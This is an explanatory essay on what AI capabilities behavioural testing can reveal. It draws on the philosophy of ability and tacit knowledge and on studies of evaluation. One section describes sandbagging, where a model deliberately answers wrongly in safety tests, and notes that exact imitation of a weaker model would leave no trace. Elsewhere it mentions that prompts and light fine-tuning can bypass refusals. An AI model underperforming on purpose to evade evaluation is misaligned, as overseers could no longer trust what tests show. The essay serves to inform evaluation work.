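# Which AI capabilities can be inferred from outputs, and which leave no observable trace

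## What a capability is, and what it means to leave a trace

People find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly by giving it tasks and examining its outputs. A developer testing whether a new model can write software gives it programming problems and runs the resulting programs. A government body worried about biological weapons may have specialists question the model and read its answers. This is called behavioural evaluation, and the tester uses only the system's inputs and outputs, without examining its internal workings. A conclusion that the system can or cannot do something goes beyond those outputs because it concerns what the system would do on other occasions. Philosophers have studied this kind of inference for human abilities, and sociologists have studied it for experts whom outsiders have to judge. Computer scientists make the same kind of inference whenever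 they base a claim about a model on a test score.

### Language models, prompts and hidden states

Most of the systems in question are large language models. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function predicts text well. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely continuations. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

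The prompt is the input text, which contains a question and often instructions, worked examples or a whole document. Hidden states are the numbers the function computes between the prompt and the scores. Ordinary users never see them, but a researcher with a copy of the model can read them and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether an answer is correct.

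A commercial chatbot contains more than the function. It may also have a filter that blocks certain outputs, standing instructions that the user does not see, and a scaffold, meaning software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps. Any claim about what "the model" can do should therefore specify which of these parts it includes. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the function as the model and treat everything around it as test conditions. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and would count a model and an especially complex scaffold together as a new model.

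### Capability and performance

A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives a similar example of a tennis player who has trained and has served many times, but is now miles from a court and has no racquet. Philosophers say that she has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she cannot serve now.

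Suppose a language model translates well from Finnish, and a user asks it for a poem about the sea. A reader of the poem learns nothing about the model's Finnish, yet a minute later, with the same parameters, the model produces a good translation of a Finnish newspaper article.

A capability is what a system would do reliably enough, under stated conditions, if it were set to do it. Performance is what the system did on a given occasion. Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. In that tradition, competence usually means the knowledge inside a system that explains what it does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the word this way and stresses that outward behaviour does not settle what the inner rules and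 states are. Capability, by contrast, concerns only what the system would do and leaves open what inside it is responsible.

The words "reliably enough" exclude flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any text a language model has produced, including a correct proof of a theorem, but nobody would conclude that it can prove theorems. How much reliability is enough depends on the purpose. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of success is above a set minimum. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful outputs such as hate speech, even a single situation in which the model produces them may be a concern.

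### What it means to set a model to a task

The definition is a conditional about what the system would do under certain circumstances. In the traditional version for people, someone has the ability to do X just when she would do X if she tried. Harding and Sharadin extend this to machines, but the word "tried" is a problem for them because they do not want to assume that a language model has intentions.

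They replace trying with a claim about explanation. On their analysis, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions (such as a prompt format and a way of picking tokens) under which outputs best explained as directed at doing X reliably succeed at X across the relevant questions. Whether an output is directed at X depends on how it changes when the input changes. Suppose the prompt asks for 23 + 34 and the model returns 57. If the model is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. An output that passes both checks counts as an attempt at addition, even if the sum is wrong.

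Setting a model to a task means putting it in conditions where its outputs pass checks of this kind. A clear instruction may be enough, but a few solved examples at the start of the prompt often work better because they specify which task the model should perform. According to Harding and Sharadin, asking the model to work step by step instead makes it more likely to succeed once it is already attempting the task. Developers also commonly adjust a finished model using human ratings of its answers, which makes it refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, this adjustment makes the model attempt the task less often but doesn't change how likely an attempt is to succeed. Special prompts can bypass the refusals, and a little further training removes them.

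The resulting test procedure is to discard every output that is not an attempt and judge reliability on the rest. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for a fraudulent email and writes five convincing ones, the refusals are little evidence of how skilled it is at fraud. But five attempts are also weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts a task on only a narrow range of questions.

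The conditional has well-known counterexamples. A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, yet she is able to make such putts. Requiring reliable success over many putts resolves this case. The philosopher Keith Lehrer gives a harder one, in which a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if he chose to but is incapable of choosing to. The machine counterpart is a model whose refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt produced an attempt at hate speech. Most people would say that this model has lost the ability, even though it may still be true that it would produce hate speech if it tried.

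Harding and Sharadin can fix their account by adding a condition from the philosophy of human ability, that some action leading to X must be practically available. Critics object that "available" is itself a word for ability. The objection is weaker for a model that produces text, because availability can mean the probability that the model assigns to the relevant strings of tokens. However, availability then varies with the prompt.

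### Why failure proves less than success

In philosophy, a disposition is a property, such as fragility, that concerns how a thing would behave in certain circumstances. The standard example of a masked disposition is a glass packed in protective material. If someone strikes the parcel, the glass does not break, but on the usual view it is still fragile. The packing blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking without changing the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen disagree. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only disposed to break when struck without its packing. This disagreement matters little to a tester, because on either view the glass breaks if someone unpacks it and strikes it.

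A content filter that caught every harmful output would act like packing around a language model. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs, although the filtered product would lack it. Anyone who obtained the model without the filter would also obtain the ability.

Most things that mask a capability in testing are more ordinary. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability in analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar. Models did worse under the more demanding methods, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. To test grammar, for example, a tester can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or check which of two sentences, differing only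 in subject-verb agreement, the model assigns a higher probability. The first method also requires the ability to answer questions about grammar, which a model may lack even when its probabilities closely follow the rules of agreement. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of reading every such failure as a missing competence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also attributes some failures to unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in the software that reads the answers.

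Failure is weaker evidence than success because a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Finding one such set establishes the capability, but ruling the capability out means excluding every set, and there is always another prompt, example or tool to try. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it common knowledge in AI evaluation that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and formally proves a related limit.

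Failure is still evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) claims only that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capability that there is otherwise good reason to ascribe. When competent testers have varied the prompts, supplied examples and tools, and seen nothing but failure, the model probably lacks the capability. Anyone who attributes every failure to another hidden obstacle makes the claim that the model has the capability impossible to test.

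### When success misleads

Dispositions can be mimicked as well as masked. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam is within earshot, and he tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it is not fragile.

The simplest way for a model to succeed without the capability is luck, which repeated testing soon reveals. A model can also copy the answer. If a prompt tells it to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34, the correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. Memorisation causes more trouble in practice. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, which often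 includes published tests. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), who found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

A model may also rely on a shortcut that happens to fit the test. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019) showed that much of the score came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premise. BERT did much worse on examples built so that these rules gave the wrong answer.

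Success therefore needs checking too, but the checks are easier to finish. A tester who suspects memorization can write new questions, and one who suspects a shortcut can build cases where the shortcut fails. Both know what kind of failure to look for, whereas a tester who suspects that some untried prompt would have turned a failure into a success has nothing so specific to look for. Whether memorization is a problem also depends on what the success is meant to support. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who only handles vases Kevin has already seen, his memory is enough for the job.

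### Traces, and four ways to miss a capability

A trace is a difference in observable output that depends on whether the capability is present. If two models differ only in that one can translate Finnish, they may respond identically when asked for a poem about the sea, but they will respond differently when asked to translate a Finnish sentence. Whether a capability leaves a trace therefore depends on the input and on what the observer counts as output. The narrowest choice is the text alone, but some testers can also see token probabilities or a log of the model's reasoning and tool use.

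Hidden states can contain information that none of these outputs makes plain. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three small open models and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They scored the answers in two ways, using the models' token probabilities and using a probe that read the hidden states. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared among the 1,000, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it. Some of the skill lies in the probe, which was trained on other questions with known answers. Recognizing a right answer that someone has supplied is also a lesser capability than producing it.

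A capability may fail to show because of the test, the system's behaviour under test, the evaluator, or the range of outputs itself.

An *unelicited* capability is one that the system has but that tests have not yet drawn out. For example, a model might fail a set of arithmetic puzzles when it must answer at once, but solve them when the prompt asks for the working. Elicitation is the search for conditions under which a capability appears, using methods such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training.

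A *withheld* capability is one that a system has but does not use when tested. For example, a model is withholding if it answers chemistry questions correctly in ordinary use but wrongly in a safety test. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model does it on purpose. More prompting may not reveal the capability, since whatever produces the wrong answers can also produce wrong answers to the new prompts.

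A capability is *unrecognised* when the output contains a trace of it but the evaluator cannot distinguish that output from the work of lesser ability. A beginner at chess who loses quickly to a club player and to a grandmaster cannot tell which opponent was stronger, though a strong player could tell from the record of the games. Tests that have become too easy create the same situation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that full transcripts from such tests still carry information about the models' capability.

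A difference between two systems is *untraceable* if no output within the range considered could reveal it. Suppose one calculator adds two-digit numbers and another looks up each sum in a stored table of all the pairs. Both give the same answer to every question about two-digit numbers, but a question about three-digit numbers would tell them apart. Harding and Sharadin accept that their check on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish capabilities that coincide under all conditions. They suggest that "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair.

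The categories can overlap. If a model withheld a capability so consistently that it matched a weaker model on every input, the difference would leave no trace, which is why Mahran holds that no behavioural evaluator can detect exact imitation. Tacit knowledge, which its holder uses but has not put or cannot put into words, is separate from all four categories. For example, a listener can hear a pianist's touch even if she can't explain it.

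## Whether skills that cannot be put into words still show in performance

Many skilled people cannot explain how they do what they do. A comedian may have no theory of humour, and a cyclist may be unable to say what keeps her upright. Someone might conclude that no test of a language model could reach this kind of knowledge, since a language model produces only text. The argument would run as follows:

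1. Nobody can articulate a tacit skill, that is, put it into words.
2. Everything a language model outputs is an articulation, because it consists of words.
3. Therefore nothing a language model outputs can show whether it has a tacit skill.

The philosophers who have written most about skill disagree about what it is, but their accounts give good reasons to reject the argument that skills that cannot be put into words leave no trace in performance. If that argument were right, behavioural evaluation of language models would miss much of what makes human experts good at their work.

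### Ryle on knowing how

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition about how to act and then acts on it.

Ryle's main objection is that the view leads to an infinite regress. Considering a proposition is something a person can do well or badly. A chess player may know hundreds of maxims, and it takes intelligence to think of the one that suits the position. If the view were correct, the player would first have to consider a proposition about which maxim to consider, and choosing that proposition intelligently would require considering another, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

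He adds that people can know every relevant fact and still perform badly. A clever chess player could teach a poor one every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The poor player might memorise and recite them all but still lose, because he does not see which one applies or how to apply it. Giving him another rule for applying them would not help, since he would have to apply that rule too.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle treats a skill as a disposition that people exercise in what they do. Unlike fragility, which nearly always shows in breaking, a skill can show in an unlimited variety of ways. A good marksman, for example, keeps hitting the target when the wind strengthens or the range changes, brings his shots closer to the centre after a miss, and can advise the person beside him on how much to allow for the wind. Ryle thinks that none of these alone identifies a marksman, but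 that a modest collection of different performances is usually enough to settle the question.

A single performance is weak evidence of skill. Ryle accepts that a skilled act may look exactly like an unskilled one. In his example, a drunk man at a chessboard may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck because most of his other moves break the rules or have no point, and because he could not explain what the move was for.

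Ryle's best-known example is a clown who trips and tumbles like a clumsy person, but does so on purpose, after much rehearsal, at the right moment, where the children can see him and without hurting himself. According to Ryle, the audience admires his skill at seeming clumsy, not some hidden event in his head. A skill is a disposition rather than an event, so a camera could not record it separately from the falls. But recordings of many evenings could show the difference between the clown and a clumsy man, who would not keep falling on cue. Testers therefore cannot rule out skill from a single clumsy output, since it may come from a highly skilled performer.

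Ryle requires more than reliable success before he calls a performance intelligent. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but he calls neither intelligent. He reserves the word for performers who apply standards to their own work, which means noticing and correcting mistakes, building on what worked and learning from others. An observer can look for these behaviors by setting tasks where something goes wrong partway through.

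### The intellectualist reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001 with an argument that starts from grammar. Someone who knows where to buy a newspaper knows the fact that a certain place sells newspapers. By analogy, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She could learn this by watching another cyclist and still fall off, so Stanley and Williamson add that she must think of the way of riding in a practical manner. They accept that this involves having complex dispositions to behave.

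They also answer the regress by arguing that people can act on their knowledge of a fact without first considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about it, yet still uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door. If this is right, Ryle's regress refutes only the version of intellectualism that requires a separate act of considering before every intelligent act. That version was Ryle's stated target, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much recent work on the subject misappropriates him. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, also questions the idea, usually credited to Ryle, that knowing how and knowing that are two types of knowledge.

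A tester does not need to decide whether know-how is a special kind of factual knowledge or something else, because both accounts connect it to dispositions to behave. The dispute matters more for people who have lost the means to perform. Stanley and Williamson say that a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play, although she is no longer able to. Her knowledge could still show in how she teaches or in the faults she hears in other people's playing, but not in a test of her own playing.

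### Polanyi and Dreyfus on what experts cannot say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, explains Polanyi's theory with a portrait of the campaigner Ida B. Wells made from many small photographs. A viewer relies on the photographs to see Wells's face, but if he looks at them one at a time, he sees other people and the face disappears. Polanyi thought that a skilled person similarly relies on many clues without attending to them. When she turns her attention to the clues to list them, she can no longer rely on them in the same way, so any list she makes will be incomplete.

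Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, takes from the education researcher Georg Hans Neuweg a distinction between a weak and a strong concept of tacit knowing. On the weak concept, the person who has the knowledge cannot put it into words but an observer can. Cycling is an example. Polanyi himself pointed out that a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and physics says how sharp the curve must be. If θ is the angle of lean, v the speed, r the radius of the curve and g the acceleration due to gravity, the cyclist is in balance when

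1/r = g tan θ / v².

At twice the speed, a cyclist leaning at the same angle needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists conform to this rule without having heard of it. On the strong concept of tacit knowledge, which Malik attributes to Polanyi, nobody could ever put this knowledge fully into words.

Neither concept makes tacit knowledge undetectable. Neuweg defines it as knowledge that shows in behaviour and that its holder cannot fully explain, and Malik writes that it "always manifests itself somehow". She uses this point against one of Polanyi's own examples, from Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates questions an untaught slave until the slave solves a geometry problem. Plato concludes that the slave had the knowledge all along. Malik objects that the slave showed no sign of it before the questioning, whereas a cyclist who cannot explain cycling is already riding competently. However,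 Neuweg's "behaviour" includes perception and thought as well as action, so his definition does not guarantee a trace in any particular kind of output, such as written text.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people come to act without following rules. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, set out the brothers' five stages:

- Novices follow explicit rules about features that they can recognise without experience.
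- Advanced beginners start to notice patterns they have met before, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain.
- Competent performers choose a plan that tells them what to attend to and what to ignore.
- Proficient performers see at once what matters in a situation but still deliberate about what to do.
- Experts in familiar situations simply act, without deliberating.

Rousse and Scapini also describe a sixth stage, mastery, for people who go on to experiment and expand what experts in the field can do. They use nursing to illustrate the progression from novice to expert. A new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs and medication times. An experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything. She may not be able to say what she noticed, but the time she acted is on record.

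Several researchers reject this picture of the expert. The psychologist Fernand Gobet argues that it badly underestimates how much analysis and search experts do, and the philosopher Barbara Montero thinks conscious thought is more common in expert action than the Dreyfus brothers allow. Ryle's account also fits it poorly, because he distinguishes skill from habit by the care the performer takes. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, argues that Ryle confuses two meanings of "automatic": succeeding without needing to pay attention, and making a mistake because one was not paying attention. They disagree about what happens while an expert acts, but all agree that experts perform better than novices.

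Dreyfus made a prediction that assumes tacit skill shows in performance. According to Lowney, he claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on human skills that nobody can write down as instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins made a similar prediction about driving in traffic, but because it requires social knowledge. Both expected machines without the right knowledge to fail visibly on the road. Self-driving cars now navigate traffic to their destinations. Lowney thinks Dreyfus and Collins were still right that these skills are important and distinctive, but that they drew the wrong conclusion about machines. A neural network can learn from examples without written instructions, and its designers often cannot say what its intermediate steps contribute. A machine may therefore have a skill that nobody, including its builders, has put into words.

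Ryle, Malik's reading of Polanyi and the predictions Lowney reports thus do not support the claim that tacit skill leaves no trace. Anyone defending it has to rely on the argument that a skill leaves none because it cannot be put into words.

### Reporting a skill and exercising it

The premise that nobody can articulate a tacit skill is doubtful, and holds only on the strong concept of tacit knowledge. Ryle would reject it because he thinks we can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Collins would accept it only for the tacit knowledge that communities hold. But suppose the premise is true, and no one will ever write down in full how to make a good joke.

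A written joke can still show a sense of humour, even if nobody can state what that skill consists in. The argument against this uses "articulate" in two senses. In the first premise, articulating a skill means stating what it consists in, while in the second, an articulation is anything made of words. The premises therefore show at most that a comedian's words never state what humour consists in. The original conclusion also requires the assumption that words can show a skill only by describing it, which is false because comedians show their skill by being funny.

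Arguing is another example. *The Concept of Mind* describes someone who pleads a case well. He meets new objections and avoids ambiguous phrases and inferences that an opponent could easily refute. He does all of this in words, but probably never mentions a rule of logic. People were already arguing skilfully before Aristotle wrote the rules down.

A person can have a skill without being able to state its rules, or the reverse. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by watching others and finding out which of his own moves they accept, and who plays correctly but cannot state the rules. If another boy could recite the rules but could not make the moves, Ryle would not say that he knew how to play. Ryle also mentions literary critics who wrote admirable rules for good prose in terrible prose, and others who wrote beautifully while defending silly theories of good writing. Asking a language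 model for ten rules of good prose therefore tests whether it knows the rules, but a tester who wants to know whether it can write well has to read something it has written.

Prose style is the clearest example of a skill that shows in performance even if the writer cannot describe it, because using the skill means producing text. The text shows the whole skill, but a reader has to be able to judge style to recognize it.

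Chess skill is fairly easy to infer from a language model's outputs. In correspondence chess, players make moves by writing them in notation and posting them to each other, so a model that outputs legal moves in this notation is playing chess. A long series of games against opponents of known strength shows how well it plays, even if it cannot explain its moves or explains them incorrectly.

Philosophers often cite chick sexers, the hatchery workers who sort day-old chicks into males and females, as experts who cannot say what they look for. The worker must handle the chick to expose the relevant area, then judge its sex from what she sees. Her judgement is a single word, and the farmer can check it when the bird grows up. If half the chicks are male, someone guessing at random would get 20 in a row right about once in a million tries. A model that accepts images could take the same test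 using photographs, and a long run of correct answers would show that it can tell the difference, even if its explanations were useless. The photographs would not test the handling. A system that accepts only text could not take the test, because no one could put into words the features the experts rely on.

Written answers may not reveal whether someone can ride a bicycle, because riding is not done in writing. A cyclist and a well-read person who has never ridden might answer every written question about cycling equally well. If they did, their answers would not show which of them could ride, but a minute on a bicycle would. *The Concept of Mind* makes the same point about surgeons, whose skill is in the movements of their hands and not in the medical truths they can state.

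Written answers cannot show that a model can ride a bicycle, because writing them is not an exercise of that skill. This would be true even if the skill could be put fully into words. Written instructions can explain completely how to fold a paper hat, but typing them out does not show that someone can fold one. Whether an output can be an exercise of a skill depends on what the system is connected to. If engineers used a model's output to steer a riderless bicycle, the numbers it wrote would be steering commands, and whether the bicycle stayed up would be evidence of the model's skill.

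### Extracting what experts do not say

If experts' tacit skill shows in what they do, someone who studies their work should be able to find things the experts left out when asked to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. Their data, which earlier researchers had collected, came from conversations between tutors and children in first to fifth grade. Each conversation ended with a mistake by the child and came with two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one that an expert wrote later. The earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the interviews into a guide with three steps: inferring the type of error, choosing a strategy and identifying the intention behind it.

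Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to write out the steps that expert teachers follow. For comparison, they had it write one guide without seeing any conversations and another that used the conversations but was limited to three steps. They tested the guides in two studies. In the first, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. In the second, people who had never tutored mathematics read one of the guides, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. The researchers recruited 100 people for each of the five groups and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored instructions or failed an attention check.

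GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. The first study averaged the scores for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the second averaged only those for usefulness and caring.

| Guide | Study 1: GPT-4o's gain over having no guide | Study 2: experts' lead over novices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
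| Written from examples, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written from examples, no limit on steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Novices who used the unrestricted guide from examples scored about as well as the experts, although the margin of error (from −0.78 to 0.61) is too wide to show that they were equal. They did 0.52 points better, relative to the experts, than novices who used the guide based on interviews. GPT-4o's unrestricted guide also did better than the one it wrote without examples, by 0.28 and 0.57 points in the two studies. Both guides drew on whatever GPT-4o already knew about teaching, so the tutors' replies must have contained something useful that GPT-4o did not supply by itself.

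The examples seem to have contained mostly encouragement. Novices with the guide from examples scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those with the interview guide, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The guide from examples includes instructions to begin by acknowledging the student's effort and end with praise. The interview guide mentions encouraging and motivating the student only as items in long lists of options. About 60% of replies by novices with the guide from examples opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guide that GPT-4o wrote without examples.

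This is weak evidence that the experts had knowledge they could not express. "Acknowledge the student's effort" is easy to say, and the experts may not have stressed it in the interviews. In the first study, general tutoring advice from two university websites did about as well overall as the guide from examples. Advice from one site scored higher than the guide on caring, but advice from both scored lower on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. Cho and colleagues found that a guide based on only a few conversations gave worse and less stable results than one based on many. They take this as a sign that the model was learning how experts make decisions, not just copying their style, but a model that copied style would also do better with more examples.

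The scores may also miss much of what expert tutors are good at, since the experts' own replies in the first study scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without a guide. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's rankings overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The main pattern held when Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with two newer models from Anthropic. With the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the guide from examples did worse than the interview guide. The experts' behaviour was the same for every model, so the weaker model either failed to find what was useful in it or failed to use it.

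### Expert output from people who are not experts

After reading a page of advice, the novices in the second study wrote replies that scored like those of experts, though nobody would call them expert tutors. Rousse and Scapini argue that generative AI has made this kind of mismatch common, because people without training or years of apprenticeship can now produce work that used to require both.

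Rousse and Scapini rely on individual cases and do not measure how often this happens. In one case, the eight-year-old daughter of one of them used ChatGPT to write lyrics and a program called Suno to compose and produce the music. Within hours her song was on Spotify next to professional recordings. They think she learned how to direct the tools and how to tell when the lyrics missed what she wanted to express. But a listener who inferred from the song that its maker could compose music would be wrong.

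Their main case is "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain whose employer gave her three months to build a live revenue-reporting system in Power BI, a program for displaying data. She had never used it and expected to need two years of courses to become even a beginner. She learned to build such reports with ChatGPT writing the code and other professionals in an online group giving advice. She still does not understand the code as a trained programmer would.

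Finished work is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be of the skill of the person who hands it in. It is still evidence that someone or something involved had the skill, and Maya with ChatGPT can clearly build reports that Maya alone could not. Ryle's remedy for a lucky success was to look at a larger and more varied set of performances. That helps less here, because a person can use the same tool to produce many varied pieces of work and to write the explanations too. To learn what the person can do, an observer has to take the tool away or watch how the person uses it.

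When Maya asked for figures for particular days, ChatGPT's code sometimes returned them for a whole fiscal year. Her fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting enabled her to catch these errors by comparing the figures with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. Someone who saw only the correct final report could not tell whether she had fixed ten mistakes or none, but watching her work or reading the drafts she rejected would reveal her skill.

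## Harry Collins's case that language models lack the knowledge held by communities

Language models learn mostly from written text, but Harry Collins, who has studied the physicists searching for gravitational waves since 1972, argues that communities hold knowledge that reaches writing late or never. He treats human intelligence as a property of societies, which individuals acquire through socialisation, picking up a group's ways of acting and judging by taking part in its life. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation. If he is right, a model could write fluently about physics and still lack a judgement that working physicists share.

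### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by the reason people have not put it into words.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not stated, because of how they happen to be related to one another. An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Sometimes nobody has yet noticed that a detail matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of the TEA laser, an early carbon dioxide laser that runs on pulses of high voltage. Its circuit included a capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) that was heavy and about the size of a car battery. Scientists who built the laser from circuit diagrams naturally stood the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, but their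 lasers did not work.

Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser tended to copy the laser's layout. They mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which made the lead short. A short lead has low inductance, meaning it does little to oppose a sudden change in current, and the laser needed this. But a scientist could get a working laser by copying the frame, without knowing anything about inductance. The explanation became widely known, and available for anyone to read, only later.

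*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body. The formula for balancing a bicycle has been published, but no cyclist can calculate fast enough to use it while riding. Collins sees no barrier to machines here, because a machine with fast enough sensors and motors could use the formula to balance.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire and update it by taking part. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of cyclists. Collins thinks nobody can write this knowledge down in full, partly because it changes as the community changes.

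Collins's case against language models concerns relational and collective knowledge. A model that learned only from documents would miss the short lead until somebody wrote about it. It would acquire collective knowledge only to the extent that text reflects it.

### Salutes and greetings

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between two kinds of action in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). Repeating the same physical movement reproduces a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a military salute. The movement in a *polimorphic* action, such as a greeting, has to change with the social situation. People greet a close friend differently from a judge in court, and someone who used the same words and gesture everywhere would at times seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

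Collins and Thorne think machines can perform mimeomorphic actions, because people perform these by imitating a mechanism that has no socialisation. By extension, they expect machines to contribute to what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They would presumably have to put mathematics in the same class, since machines have produced new results in it.

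The distinction affects how many situations a behavioural evaluation has to cover. One good salute is fair evidence that a robot can salute, but a good greeting might be a stock phrase that happened to suit the occasion, so a tester needs to test greetings with different people and in different circumstances.

### A paper that physicists would not read

In late 2010 a physicist sent Collins a paper arguing that the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), an international programme costing about a billion dollars, could never detect a gravitational wave. LIGO looks for tiny effects on laser light travelling through a vacuum, but the paper claimed that any effect would appear only if the light travelled through an insulating material.

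In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins calls the author "John Clapham" to protect his identity. Clapham worked in the physics department of an established university and had published the paper in a physics journal. A gravitational-wave physicist told Collins that the text was good, the figures were clear, and the author knew how to write a scientific paper. Collins emailed the paper to twelve scientists in the field and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, most of them senior, and none intended to study it further. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham, and none had heard of the paper.

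Their reasons had little to do with its equations. Four mentioned the references, which were mostly to Clapham's own work and to a few papers in the same or other little-known journals. One looked through the journal's website and found that the same small group of authors appeared in most issues and that its editors often acted as referees. Another thought the style of the abstract was "completely nutty". Several recognised an attack on Einstein's theory of relativity, a type of argument that physicists regard as long outdated. A senior theorist said he had ignored such papers since the mid-1990s, and Collins comments that most physicists had stopped reading them decades earlier.

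Only one respondent said he could reject the paper on technical grounds alone. He relied on calculations he had done years before, which assumed some of the things Clapham disputed. Two others admitted that Clapham might have seen something everyone else had missed, but thought it unlikely. In 2016 LIGO scientists published a detection, which Clapham had said their instrument could not achieve. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) report in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* that mainstream scientists agreed to a remarkable degree that the detection was sound, while critics on the fringe of physics were disputing it within days.

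Collins argues that an outsider could not have reached the physicists' verdict from the paper itself. He uses himself as a test case, since he knew the gravitational-wave community well but had not trained as a physicist. Like most of the respondents, he had never heard of the journal. This made them suspicious because they knew which journals a physicist ought to have heard of. Collins lacked that knowledge, so he could infer nothing from not recognizing the journal. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs.

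The references were a more promising clue for an outsider, since anyone can count self-citations. But one respondent pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. To excuse Collins, a reader would need to know that he had spent decades on a subject few others studied.

Outsiders who misjudge a scientific literature can do serious harm. In 1999, South African president Thabo Mbeki told parliamentarians to read the large literature on the internet alleging that the drug AZT was dangerous. Doctors elsewhere were giving AZT to pregnant women to protect their babies from HIV. Collins says mainstream scientists by then had virtually no disagreement about this short-term use, but someone who only read the papers could easily have thought they did.

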